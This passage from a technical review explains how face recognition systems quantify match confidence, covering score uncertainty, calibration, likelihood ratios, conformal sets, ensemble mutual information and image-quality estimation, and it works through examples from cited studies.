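The formula holds if errors in different dimensions are independent, which Huber and colleagues assume for simplicity. If every dimension of an embedding is equally uncertain, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{\Delta_x^2+\Delta_y^2}$. A gallery image with an uncertainty of 0.03 and a blurred probe with an uncertainty of 0.04 then give a score uncertainty of 0.05.

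To get from the score to the decision, they replace the hard threshold with an S-shaped curve, $\delta(s)=1/(1+e^{-\alpha(s-\tau)})$, which is steepest at the threshold. An uncertain score matters most where the curve is steep, so the confidence is

$$\Lambda = 1-\alpha\,\delta(s)\,(1-\delta(s))\,\Delta_s .$$

(The standard propagation rule gives this form. The formula printed in the paper lacks some of the squares, presumably by mistake.) With $\alpha=5$, a score exactly on the threshold gets a confidence of 0.975 if its uncertainty is 0.02 and 0.94 if its uncertainty is 0.05. A score 0.3 away from the threshold with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.963, which is less than the score on the threshold with an uncertainty of 0.02. These values are not probabilities, since a decision on the threshold can hardly be 94% certain, and only their order is useful. The curve is also symmetric around the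 threshold, so the measure treats matches and rejections alike, a fault it shares with plain distance.

Huber and colleagues tested the new measure with three matchers on two image collections of mixed quality: Adience, with 26,000 images of more than 2,000 people, and XQLFW, which includes artificially degraded photographs. They set the threshold for a false match rate of one in a thousand and drew error-versus-discard curves for the share of genuine pairs the matcher missed. The measure beat plain distance slightly on Adience and by more on XQLFW. Removing the pairs with the most uncertain scores also reduced misses, although in some cases a simpler rule, removing pairs by the lower of their two image quality scores, did better. The curves cover only missed genuine pairs, so they don't show whether the measure would catch false matches, the error that puts an innocent person under suspicion.

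### Calibrating the score

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, aim for a number that people can read as a probability. They too start from distance, but rescale it so that a score on the threshold gives 50% and a score at either end of the cosine scale gives 100%:

$$c=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\begin{cases}\dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{for a match}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\tau-s}{1+\tau} & \text{for a non-match}\end{cases}$$

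With a threshold of 0.30, a score of 0.65 becomes a confidence of 75%. On LFW, a collection of web photographs, their best network was right in 99.55% of its decisions, but its average confidence by this formula was only 70.65%. Real scores cover only part of the range from −1 to 1, so few convert to a confidence near 100%.

To correct this, Xu and colleagues scale and shift the angle between the embeddings, $\psi(s)=\cos(w\arccos s+b)$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted on labelled pairs. They apply the same function to the threshold. Because $w$ is positive, the scores keep their order and every decision stays the same. The expected calibration error of the best network fell from 28.48% to 0.78% on LFW, and from 29.64% to 0.47% on IJB-C at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

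The expected calibration error on IJB-C is a poor guide to how far an investigator can trust a match, because it weights every pair equally and almost all the pairs showed different people. The test had 19,557 pairs of the same person and more than 15.6 million pairs of different people, so a system that always answered "different people" would have been right 99.88% of the time. If the stated confidence of every match were off by 50 percentage points, the average would change by less than a tenth of a point.

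Calibration also depends on where the calibration pairs came from. The adjustment of Xu and colleagues carried over well from IJB-C to LFW, with errors between 1% and 2%, but LFW is easy for matchers. In *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality*, Dutta (2015) compared a supplier's published error curve for a commercial system with the system's results on three collections of frontal, evenly lit, expressionless faces. Even under those good conditions, the results differed markedly from the published curve. The system is long out of date, but buyers today still face the question of whether a supplier's test images resemble their own.

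Xu and colleagues also describe a failure that no adjustment of the score can repair. If two blurred images score high because of their shared defect, a calibrated formula turns that into high confidence. They therefore train an extra branch of the network to estimate a variance for each image, and carry it through to an uncertainty $\sigma_c$ in the confidence, much as Huber and colleagues do. The final confidence is

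$$\tilde{C}=\mu_c-\alpha\left(\sigma_c-\bar{\sigma}_c\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the calibrated confidence and $\bar{\sigma}_c$ is the average uncertainty over the calibration pairs. Take a pair with a calibrated confidence of 95%, an average uncertainty of 0.02, and $\alpha=2$. If the pair's own uncertainty is 0.06, its confidence drops to 87%. If it is 0.01, the confidence rises to 97%. Subtracting the average keeps the correction from making the system underconfident overall.

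In error-versus-discard tests on IJB-C and a kinship dataset, this correction placed errors earlier in the discard order than calibrated confidence alone did, and both outperformed the measure of Huber and colleagues. On IJB-C it also raised the calibration error from 0.45% to 1.36% at $\alpha=2$, and the formula does not cap the result at 100%. The better ranking probably outweighs these drawbacks for deferral, but the result is no longer quite the probability that Xu and colleagues set out to produce.

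### The tail of strangers' scores

The methods above are for verification. In a search, the top score tends to be high even if the person being searched for is not in the gallery. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, can estimate how high.

Its central theorem concerns the part of a distribution above a high cut-off $u$. As *C2AE* (2019), a method for recognising images of unknown categories, sets out, the excess over $u$ approximately follows one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, for a large class of underlying distributions:

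$$P(S>u+x \mid S>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the curve becomes the exponential $e^{-x/\beta}$. The theorem applies only if the samples are independent and come from a single distribution, and the cut-off is high enough.

In King's search for his own face, for example, the ten strangers' scores ran from 0.374 down to 0.329. If strangers' scores have an exponential tail, the expected gap between the best and second-best is $\beta$, the next is $\beta/2$, then $\beta/3$, and so on. The nine expected gaps add up to about $2.83\beta$, and the actual total was 0.045, so $\beta$ is about 0.016. The top gap was only 0.002, so the first candidate does not stand out. For a gap that strangers alone would produce once in a thousand searches, the top score would have to be about 0.48.

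Other methods fit a separate tail for each gallery member. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) measured the distances from a gallery member to many training images of other people, kept the smallest, and fitted a Weibull curve, another curve from extreme value theory. The curve converts a probe's distance into a probability that it belongs to that person. According to Pangelinan and colleagues, thresholding these probabilities worked better than thresholding ordinary scores on a test built from LFW. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026), which covers recognising people by their whole appearance, uses a simpler version. For each gallery member, it takes the top tenth of scores from other people and calibrates new scores against the average and standard deviation of those scores. If the top tenth averages 0.35 for one man and 0.22 for another,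 a score of 0.40 is unremarkable for the first but unusually high for the second.

Developers choose the number of scores in the tail by trial and error. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), a study of general image recognition, found that longer tails made the system better at rejecting unfamiliar images, but overall performance fell once the tail had more than 20 scores.

Face galleries do not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Relatives and duplicate records do not behave like independent strangers, and their scores fall in the part of the distribution that the curve describes. Image conditions are a bigger problem. Dutta found that non-match scores changed with pose, noise and blur, and concluded that predictors built only on scores are unstable. With newer matchers and clear gallery images, Bhatta and colleagues found that the highest non-match score barely changed as the probe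 got worse. A tail fitted to clear images may therefore remain accurate when only the probe is poor. If the gallery image has the same defect as the probe, strangers score higher than the fitted curve predicts, so an ordinary score looks exceptional. Even a well-fitted tail only estimates how often strangers would score this high, which is not the probability that the match is wrong.

### Likelihood ratios

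Forensic scientists deal with that gap by reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the probability of the conclusion. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if both items come from the same source, divided by its probability if the crime-scene item comes from a random other source. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{odds after the comparison}=\text{likelihood ratio}\times\text{odds before it} .$$

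*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) compares two ways of computing the likelihood ratio. A feature-based ratio models the measurements themselves, so it accounts for both how similar the two items are and how typical the crime-scene item is of the population. Sharing a rare feature therefore counts for more than sharing a common one. A score-based ratio first reduces the pair to a single similarity score, then compares how often that score occurs in same-source and different-source pairs. This is much easier to fit, but it no longer accounts for typicality. Two pairs of faces that both score 0.40 get the same ratio, even if one pair has a very common kind of face.

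Feature-based models must accurately describe how measurements are distributed in many dimensions, and the usual assumption of bell curves often fits badly. Vergeer trained such a model on measurements of glass fragments, the way a neural network is trained, and improved the main error measure by an average factor of 4.5 over earlier feature-based systems. A state-of-the-art system was still better by a factor of 1.5. Vergeer also cites an improvement from 0.189 to 0.163 on the same measure, where 0 is perfect, for neural-network embeddings of voices, which resemble face embeddings more closely than glass measurements do. For now, the score-based ratio is the practical choice for faces.

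The invented matcher shows how much such a ratio depends on image conditions. The table uses the same standard deviations and changes only the averages.

| Images | Average score, same person | Average score, different people | Likelihood ratio at 0.15 | Likelihood ratio at 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 0.60 | 0 | 1/19 | 7,900 |
| Blurred probe, clear gallery picture | 0.35 | 0 | 1.9 | 38,000 |
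| Same defect in both | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1/70 | 1/5 |

A similarity score of 0.15 is evidence against a match if both images are clear, but weak evidence for a match if the probe image is blurred. A score of 0.333 is strong evidence for a match if both images are clear, but evidence against a match if they share a defect. An examiner who applied the likelihood ratio for clear images to a pair with a shared defect would overstate the evidence for a match by a factor of about 40,000.

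One remedy is to make the ratio depend on measured quality. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) does this for software that distinguishes real images from generated ones. It fits one bell curve to the scores of real images and another to the scores of fake ones, and both curves vary with image quality. The curves overlap more for poor images, which moves the logarithm of the ratio towards zero, where zero means no evidence either way. For faces, the fit would have to include the quality of both pictures, and it would need enough pairs with known answers in every combination of conditions.

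A search also changes the odds before the comparison. Suppose a gallery holds a million people, the person in the probe is certainly one of them, and each is equally likely beforehand. The odds on any particular member are about one to a million. A ratio of 7,900 raises them to about 1 to 127, or less than 1%. With clear images, the score would have to reach about 0.39 before the candidate was more likely than not to be the right person. If the person might not be enrolled, the score would have to be even higher.

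### A set of names with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of names rather than a probability for any one name. It guarantees that the set contains the right name in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. For each possible name, the method computes how unusual the new case would be if that name were correct, and ranks the result among cases with known answers. It keeps every name that doesn't make the case look too unusual. The guarantee holds for any matcher, but a bad one produces large sets.

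The method does need exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the reference cases must be interchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and drawn one at random. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that even this is not enough when new people can appear. Sets made only of enrolled names cannot include someone who is not enrolled, so coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) cannot exceed the share of searches that are for enrolled people. If 10 searches in 1,000 are for enrolled people, coverage can be at most 1%, whatever level the operator requested.

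Their solution adds a "joker", which stands for a new person, to the set whenever the data cannot rule one out. They tested it on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, using FaceNet embeddings and a target of 80%. The standard method missed the target when there were few reference images, which made new faces common, while the method with the joker met it in every case.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80% of probes are sharp and their sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, the average would still be 80% even if the sets for blurred probes contained it only 40% of the time. Police searches are also unlikely to satisfy exchangeability when the reference cases are mugshots and the probe is a frame from a security camera. Xie, Zhou and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

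### The chance that the person is enrolled

If only 1% of the people searched for are enrolled, even an accurate system returns many wrong names. With a hit rate of 99% and an FPIR of 0.003, about 77% of the names it returns are correct. With poor images, the hit rate might be 80% and the FPIR 0.2, which is in line with the rates "upwards of 20%" that Pangelinan and colleagues mention. In 1,000 searches, 10 of them for enrolled people, the system would return 8 correct names and 198 false ones, so about 4% would be correct.

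In general, if a share $\pi$ of the people are enrolled, $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ is the FPIR, the share of returned names that are right is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f} .$$

The ratio $h/f$ is the likelihood ratio for the system returning any name. It is 330 in the good case and 4 in the poor one. The prior odds are 1 to 99 in both cases.

| Share of people enrolled | Names right, good images | Names right, poor images |
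|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 4% |
| 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 80% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that whenever the system matches an enrolled person, it gives the right name. When Pangelinan and colleagues tested severely degraded probes, the top candidate was the right person for only 66% to 84% of the enrolled probes that passed the threshold, even though they had tuned the threshold to those conditions.

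The answer "not in the gallery", unlike a named match, becomes less reliable as the enrolled share rises. In the poor case with 1% enrolled, the system gives that answer 794 times and is wrong only twice, because hardly anyone is enrolled. With half the people enrolled, it is wrong in 100 of 500 such answers. With the same error rates, a matcher can therefore be unreliable when it gives a name and highly reliable when it gives none, or the reverse, depending on whom the agency searches for.

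An operator who knows neither the image conditions nor the enrolled share can still use a score to rank comparisons of similar pictures, or to state how rarely pictures of two different people scored that high in a particular test. To turn the score into the probability that this is the right person, the operator needs both. Software can estimate the image conditions from the pictures, at least roughly. The enrolled share is harder to estimate because, as Pangelinan and colleagues point out, an investigator with surveillance footage cannot know beforehand whether the person was ever enrolled. An agency could estimate the share from past cases in which it eventually learned who the person was. But it is more likely to have learned this when the search found someone, so the estimate would probably be too high, and so would every confidence computed from it.

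## What do entropy and mutual information measure in an ensemble?

An operator often knows too little about the picture and the population to turn a single matcher's score into a probability. An ensemble, which is a set of separately trained models whose outputs the operator combines or compares, adds another kind of evidence. If the models name different people for the same picture, at most one of those names is right, so disagreement might serve as a warning. The usual measures of an ensemble's uncertainty are entropy and mutual information.

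### Splitting entropy in two

Suppose a model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ to $K$ possible names. The entropy of these probabilities is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k .$$

It is zero when one name has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all names are equally likely. For two names the maximum is 0.69. (Some papers use logarithms to base 2, which makes the maximum for two names 1.)

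With $M$ models there are two ways to arrive at a single entropy. One is to average the probabilities and take the entropy of the average, which gives the predictive entropy. The other is to take each model's entropy and average those, which gives the expected entropy. The first is never smaller than the second, and the gap between them is the mutual information:

$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}},\qquad \bar p=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m .$$

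Take five models and two candidates, Adam and Ben.

| Probability that each model gives to Adam | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 from all five | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.95 from three, 0.05 from two | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 from all five | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The split ensemble and the undecided one have nearly the same predictive entropy. In the split ensemble, each model assigns nearly all its probability to one person, but that person differs between models, while in the undecided one every model assigns the candidates equal probability.

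The term "mutual information" comes from imagining that one of the models is picked at random. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) defines it as the information that the model's index and the predicted class give about each other. With five models, it therefore cannot exceed $\ln 5$, or 1.61, however many people are in the gallery. In the split case, the uncertainty about the name is 0.68 before we know which model was picked and averages 0.20 afterwards.

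### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers read the three quantities as kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the standard reading, in which predictive entropy is the total uncertainty, expected entropy is the aleatoric part and mutual information is the epistemic part. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from information missing from the image. If a picture is too blurred to tell two brothers apart, every good model should give them about even odds, and more training would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the models have not learned. Networks that start from different random values tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

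Strictly, the second reading needs a probability distribution over all the models that the training data allow. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls mutual information a fundamentally Bayesian quantity because it treats the model's parameters as random. An ensemble approximates that distribution with a small set of trained networks. According to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the resources needed for training usually limit ensembles to between five and ten networks, so some plausible models will be missing.

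If the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were reliable, it would be useful for deferral. High aleatoric uncertainty would suggest looking for a better picture, because a human reviewer would see the same blurred one. High epistemic uncertainty would suggest that a person or a better model might succeed where the current model fails.

### Objections to the reading

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. A learner that knows nothing about a yes/no question might consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible, but its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, with another 0.72 counted as aleatoric. The maximum of 1 bit goes to a learner that has narrowed the question down to "certainly yes" or "certainly no", and so knows a good deal.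 Similarly, if five models give Adam probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the mutual information is 0.18 nats, well under half of what the three-to-two split produces.

For the same gap between two models' probabilities, mutual information is also larger near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Two models that give 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.02, and two that give 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.07. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead uses the variance of the models' probabilities, which is 0.01 for both pairs. But variance, like mutual information, is zero whenever all the models give the same probability.

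A more basic objection is that the two parts are only the ensemble's estimates. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines the reducible part as the drop in entropy that would follow from training on unlimited further data. Nobody can observe that drop, and the paper warns that mutual information may estimate it badly. The aleatoric estimate can be inaccurate too. In the experiments of Wimmer and colleagues, it usually fell as the training set grew, although more training pictures do not make the test pictures less ambiguous. Part of the estimate evidently came from the networks' lack of training rather than noise in the images.

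Wimmer and colleagues' most relevant experiment for poor face images used ensembles of ten networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs. As the resolution dropped, eventually to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and expected entropy rose, but mutual information stayed very low. An operator who deferred cases by mutual information alone would have had almost no warning of the errors. How far this applies to face matchers depends partly on whether the networks had also trained on shrunken images, which the main text does not specify. A network trained on many tiny pictures can learn that they are ambiguous, but without that training it may respond to them more erratically.

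### Which part should decide a deferral?

Chow's rule bases deferral on the probability that the answer is wrong, whatever the reason for the error, so the epistemic part would not be the right signal even if the split were perfect. Bickford Smith and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the general principle that the loss that matters for a decision determines how to measure uncertainty. If every wrong name is equally bad, their formula measures uncertainty as one minus the highest average probability. That is 10%, 41% and 50% for the three ensembles in the table, so the undecided ensemble should be the first to defer. Ranked by mutual information, it would tie for last with the ensemble that gives Adam 0.9.

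Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove the general result that, to minimise errors among the cases it accepts, a system should rank cases by the sum of true aleatoric and true epistemic uncertainty. Ranking by the epistemic part alone instead minimises regret, the extra error compared with the best possible predictor. If even the best predictor would be wrong half the time on a case, a model that does equally well has no regret on it.

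How much the choice matters depends on the data. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on photographs that had each been labelled by about fifty people. Ranking the methods by total error or by regret gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.96, because images with high total error also tended to have high regret. On one set of tree photographs, with networks trained on the full spread of human answers, the correlation was only 0.25. Searches with blurred probes may be closer to the tree example, since much of the error comes from information missing from the picture.

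*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that, as expected, the highest probability was better than mutual information at picking out misclassified images in ordinary image classification, while mutual information was better at detecting images unlike anything in the training data. Success at detecting unfamiliar images is weak evidence of success at catching misidentified faces, and vice versa.

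### Errors that every model shares

In the first row of the table, all five models give Adam 0.9. If the person is Ben, mutual information is still zero. A little algebra shows why no measure of disagreement can help here. Suppose model $m$ scores a wrong candidate too high by $b+e_m$, where $b$ is the part of the error common to all the models and $e_m$ is peculiar to one. The difference between the errors of models 1 and 2 is

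$$(b+e_1)-(b+e_2)=e_1-e_2 .$$

The common part $b$ cancels, so the models disagree equally whether $b$ is 0.01 or 0.50. Statisticians call the common part the bias, and the spread of the remaining parts the variance. Paplhám and colleagues cite experiments by Jiménez and colleagues on synthetic data with known answers. In those experiments, methods of this kind captured only part of the variance and none of the bias.

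Face matchers can share errors for several reasons. Networks trained on the same photographs learn from the same wrong labels and from too few examples of certain faces or of poor images. Networks with the same architecture and training objective probably rely on similar features. All of them receive the same pixels, cropped and aligned by the same software, so a shadow that changes the apparent shape of a jaw changes it for every member. The cluster of unreadable faces that Deng and colleagues found, for example, was largely the same in every matcher. Agreement between matchers from different developers may or may not be better evidence, but the members of a standard ensemble often differ in little more than their random starting values.

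Training can also reduce disagreement directly. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) proves that when networks learn from one another, a falling training loss lowers an upper limit on their mutual information. The paper presents this as an advantage, which it is if the networks correct each other's mistakes, but mutual information would fall just as far if they all adopted the same mistake.

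### Turning similarities into probabilities

All these formulas start from probabilities, but a matcher produces similarities. The earlier formula with the scaling constant $\kappa$ converts similarities into probabilities, though the results depend heavily on choices unrelated to the face in the picture.

Mutual information depends on the scaling constant $\kappa$. Suppose three matchers score Adam 0.40 and Ben 0.35, and two have the scores the other way round. With $\kappa=64$, each matcher gives the candidate it scores higher a probability of 96%, and the mutual information is 0.51. With $\kappa=10$, that probability is 62% and the mutual information is 0.03. The same scores therefore suggest serious conflict at one setting and almost none at the other. An ensemble whose members use different score scales would need a separate constant for each member, fitted on pairs with known answers.

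Entropy also depends on gallery size. Suppose the best candidate scores 0.40, every other candidate scores 0.15, and $\kappa$ is 32. In a gallery of 1,000, the best candidate gets 75% of the probability and the entropy is 2.3. In a gallery of a million, the same score gets 0.3% and the entropy is 13.8, practically the maximum. A deferral threshold chosen for one gallery is therefore useless for the other. Mutual information between five models cannot exceed 1.61, so it can account for only a small part of the entropy in the large gallery.

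The last choice is how to handle people who are not enrolled. In the earlier example, a candidate who scored only 0.32 got 98% because the probabilities covered only gallery members. One remedy is to add a "not in the gallery" option with a fixed score. If that score is 0.40 and $\kappa$ is 64, the candidate's 98% drops to 0.6% and almost all the rest goes to "not in the gallery". The entropy is low with or without this option. The fixed score acts as a threshold, and choosing it raises the same difficulties as choosing any other threshold.

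A Bayesian network can make these choices explicit for surveillance pictures. It is a diagram of variables, such as whether the person is enrolled, how blurred the picture is and what score the search returns, with arrows showing which variables affect which. The designer supplies or estimates a probability table or curve for each variable, and Bayes' rule turns an observed score into probabilities for the possible answers. With even odds beforehand, the previous section's likelihood ratios for a score of 0.15 give a 5% chance of a match (entropy 0.20) if both pictures are clear and a 66% chance (entropy 0.64) if the probe is blurred. The network needs no ensemble, so its entropy reflects the designer's probabilities rather than disagreement between models. If those probabilities are wrong for a particular camera, the entropy will be wrong too.

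### Repeated passes through one network

Wandzik, Vicente Garcia and Krüger (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Residual Neural Networks*, avoid the conversion to probabilities by counting decisions. Their method works with residual networks, in which each block of layers has a connection that bypasses it. During training and again in use, the software skips a random selection of blocks, so each pass through the network gives a slightly different embedding. To compare two face images, they run each through the network many times (50 in the experiments), compare the resulting embeddings across the two images, and apply the usual threshold to every comparison. If a share $y$ of the comparisons comes out as a match, the uncertainty is

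$$H(y)=-y\log_2 y-(1-y)\log_2(1-y) .$$

In one example, a correct decision had an entropy of 0.27, which corresponds to about 5% of comparisons disagreeing with the majority. A wrong decision had an entropy of 0.98, which corresponds to about 42% disagreeing.

This entropy behaves more like mutual information than like predictive entropy in classification, to which Wandzik and colleagues compare it. A yes/no decision counts as probability 0 or 1, so each comparison has zero entropy. The expected entropy is therefore zero, and all the entropy of the vote comes from disagreement between passes. If the scores stay on one side of the threshold in every pass, the measured uncertainty is zero, whether they are close to the threshold or far from it. In the earlier example, an enrolled man's blurred picture scores far below the threshold. If that score varies little between passes, every comparison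 rejects him and the measured uncertainty is zero.

The passes also come from a single trained network, which makes shared errors more likely than with separate networks.

Wandzik and colleagues tested morphs, images that blend two people's faces and could be used to obtain a passport that both can use. They set the threshold for a false match rate of one in a thousand and varied the blend from 10% to 90%. For a network trained on 1,000 people, entropy peaked at an even blend, where the image belongs equally to both people. A network trained on only 100 people had higher entropy overall, even where most of its decisions were right, and accepted more false matches. This fits the idea that entropy reflects a lack of training. They did not test whether entropy ranks errors above correct decisions on ordinary photographs. Morphs also differ from blurred images, because they are sharp and contain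 conflicting evidence, while blurred images contain little evidence.

### Bayesian Ensemble Averaging

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Knowledge Distillation of Face Ensembles*, apply the split directly to embeddings. (This is a different team from the Xu, Zhang and Zhou of the calibration method.) Two separately trained matchers normally place the same person in unrelated directions, so averaging their embeddings would be meaningless. The team therefore trains one network together with a table that holds one direction for each person in the training set. They then freeze the table and train the other networks to match it.

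Each network also gets a small extra module that estimates a concentration $\kappa_i$, which here measures how precisely the image fixes the embedding. The output of network $i$ is then a cloud of possible embeddings around a direction $\mu_i$, tight for a good image and wide for a poor one. Bayesian Ensemble Averaging (BEA) combines the clouds:

$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\sum_i\kappa_i\mu_i}{\left\lVert\sum_i\kappa_i\mu_i\right\rVert},\qquad \bar\kappa=\frac1n\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa_i\mu_i\right\rVert .$$

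The combined direction $\tilde\mu$ is the embedding, and networks with more precise estimates get more weight. Xu and colleagues prove that in a very large ensemble whose concentration modules all behave alike, $\bar\kappa$ falls steadily as aleatoric uncertainty rises, so they use $\bar\kappa$ to measure image quality.

Disagreement between the networks also shortens the sum, but only slightly. *Appendices for Probablisitic Knowledge Distillation of Face Ensembles* reports that two networks' embeddings of the same image typically differ by about 16 degrees. If all five networks have the same concentration and every pair differs by 16 degrees, $\bar\kappa$ is only 1.6% lower than with perfect agreement, whereas halving every concentration halves $\bar\kappa$. A low $\bar\kappa$ is therefore mainly a sign of a poor image and a weak indicator of disagreement between the networks.

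To measure the conflict, Xu and colleagues compute the entropy of the five clouds combined and subtract the average entropy of the individual clouds. The subtraction is the same as before, but the probabilities are over positions in the embedding space instead of names. The calculation therefore leaves out the scaling constant for similarities, the gallery size and the option for unenrolled people, and its result depends on the probe alone. A man whose twin is in the gallery gets the same epistemic uncertainty as he would if nobody there looked like him, though his risk of being misidentified is far higher.

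The team had a reason to avoid probabilities over named people. A network that has to choose among the 617,970 people in a training set can give the wrong person a high probability. For one image in the team's appendices, the wrong person got 93% and the right one about 0.001%.

BEA clearly improved accuracy. On IJB-C, at a false match rate of one in 100,000, a single network found 91.0% of genuine pairs, a plain average of the ensemble 92.7%, and BEA 93.5%. At one in 10,000, the figures were 94.8%, 95.7% and 96.4%. The team's method also outperformed the alternatives in a separate test that discarded the lowest-confidence images before verification, but that test used the aleatoric signal to measure confidence.

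Xu and colleagues also used epistemic uncertainty to tell faces from other images. The other images were random noise, cartoon faces, and patches of photographs that leading face detectors had mistaken for faces. Real faces had clearly lower epistemic uncertainty than any of these. Checking this uncertainty before a search could help catch false detections, which would otherwise produce candidate lists like any other probe. However, they call the experiment a qualitative exploration, and it does not cover blurred faces or compare correct identifications with wrong ones.

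Running five networks on every image takes a lot of computation, so the team also trains one smaller network to reproduce the ensemble's combined direction and $\bar\kappa$. One version needs about 91% less storage. The smaller network produces a single cloud, so an operator who deploys it still has the measure of image quality but can no longer calculate how much the original members disagreed.

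### What a direct test would look like

Neither of these face recognition papers defers searches based on mutual information, and there may be no published test of doing so. A study of thyroid ultrasound shows how such deferral could work. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to judge whether a nodule was malignant. The system sent images with high mutual information to a radiologist. For the rest, it advised against a biopsy if the probability of cancer was low, recommended one if it was high, and deferred if it was in between. The researchers used separate sets of images to train the networks, calibrate each one's probabilities, choose the thresholds and test the system.

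With the main thresholds, the system deferred 31% of 5,000 images and advised against a biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant ones. But mutual information was the worst of the three signals tested at ranking images by their risk of error. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate among accepted images was 4.5% with mutual information, 3.6% with the variance of the networks' probabilities, and 3.1% with the highest average probability. When there are only two possible answers, the highest probability ranks cases in the same order as predictive entropy, so total uncertainty was a better signal than its epistemic part, as the theory predicts. A single network's highest probability gave an error rate of 3.2% on average, which was also lower than the rate with the disagreement among all five networks.

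Sadib and colleagues then applied a stricter version of the system, without adjusting it, to 614 images from another collection. Disagreement rose sharply, and the system sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist. It recommended biopsies for 94 images that passed the disagreement check, but 22 of those nodules, nearly a quarter, were benign. The warning worked to some extent, but only by deferring most of the cases. No radiologist read the deferred images for the study, so it did not measure how well people would have judged them.

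A face version would need searches for both enrolled and unenrolled people, with clear and degraded probes, and would need to count each kind of error separately. The method for converting similarities to probabilities should be fixed before the test, with "not enrolled" as one of the possible outcomes. All pictures of one person should be in the same subset. Sadib and colleagues could not guarantee this for their patients because the published images carry no patient identifiers, but face collections usually record each person's identity. The signals compared should include a single good matcher's score and highest probability, because running five networks for every search is worthwhile only if their disagreement reveals errors that those two signals do not.

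## What does image quality add, as a signal and as a weight?

A low score alone cannot show whether the person is missing from the gallery or the probe is unreadable, but an estimate of the probe's quality can help. Xie and colleagues show two pairs of pictures with similar, low scores from one matcher. The first pair shows the same person, but one picture is too poor to match. The second shows two different people in good pictures, and PCNet, the team's small network for predicting how recognisable a face is, gives this pair a confidence of 0.95. The low score is therefore good evidence of different people in the second pair but means little in the first.

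Quality here means usefulness for recognition. Atzori, Boutros and Damer (2025) point out in *ViT-FIQA* that a picture can look excellent to people and still make a poor probe because the head is turned too far or something covers the face.

### Estimating quality from one image

Xie and colleagues trained PCNet on a matcher's scores, so nobody had to rate the pictures by hand. They split a collection of pictures of about 8,600 people into two halves by person, trained a matcher on one half and used it to score pairs of pictures of the same person in the other. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, which produced about 500 million scores in total. Two perfect pictures of the same person should score 1, so they assumed that any shortfall came entirely from information missing in the worse picture. If a pair scores 0.3 and PCNet predicts 0.9 and 0.4 for its two pictures, training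 lowers the 0.4 and leaves the 0.9 unchanged.

Another approach needs no quality labels at all. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, in *SER-FIQ*, run one picture through a matcher 100 times with different parts of the network switched off, and measure how far apart the resulting embeddings are. If $\bar d$ is the average distance between them, the quality is

$$Q=\frac{2}{1+e^{\bar d}} .$$

Identical embeddings give a quality of 1, an average distance of 0.2 gives 0.90, and an average distance of 0.8 gives 0.62. Huber and colleagues used the same dropout to estimate the uncertainty of a score. Repeating only the last layers of the network keeps the amount of computation small.

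MagFace, a training method from 2021, uses the length of the raw embedding, which most matchers discard by rescaling every embedding to length one. As Terhörst, Ihlefeld and colleagues explain in *QMagFace*, the training rewards long embeddings but also requires an image with a long embedding to lie closer to the centre of its person's cluster. Only good images can satisfy both conditions, so length becomes a measure of image quality.

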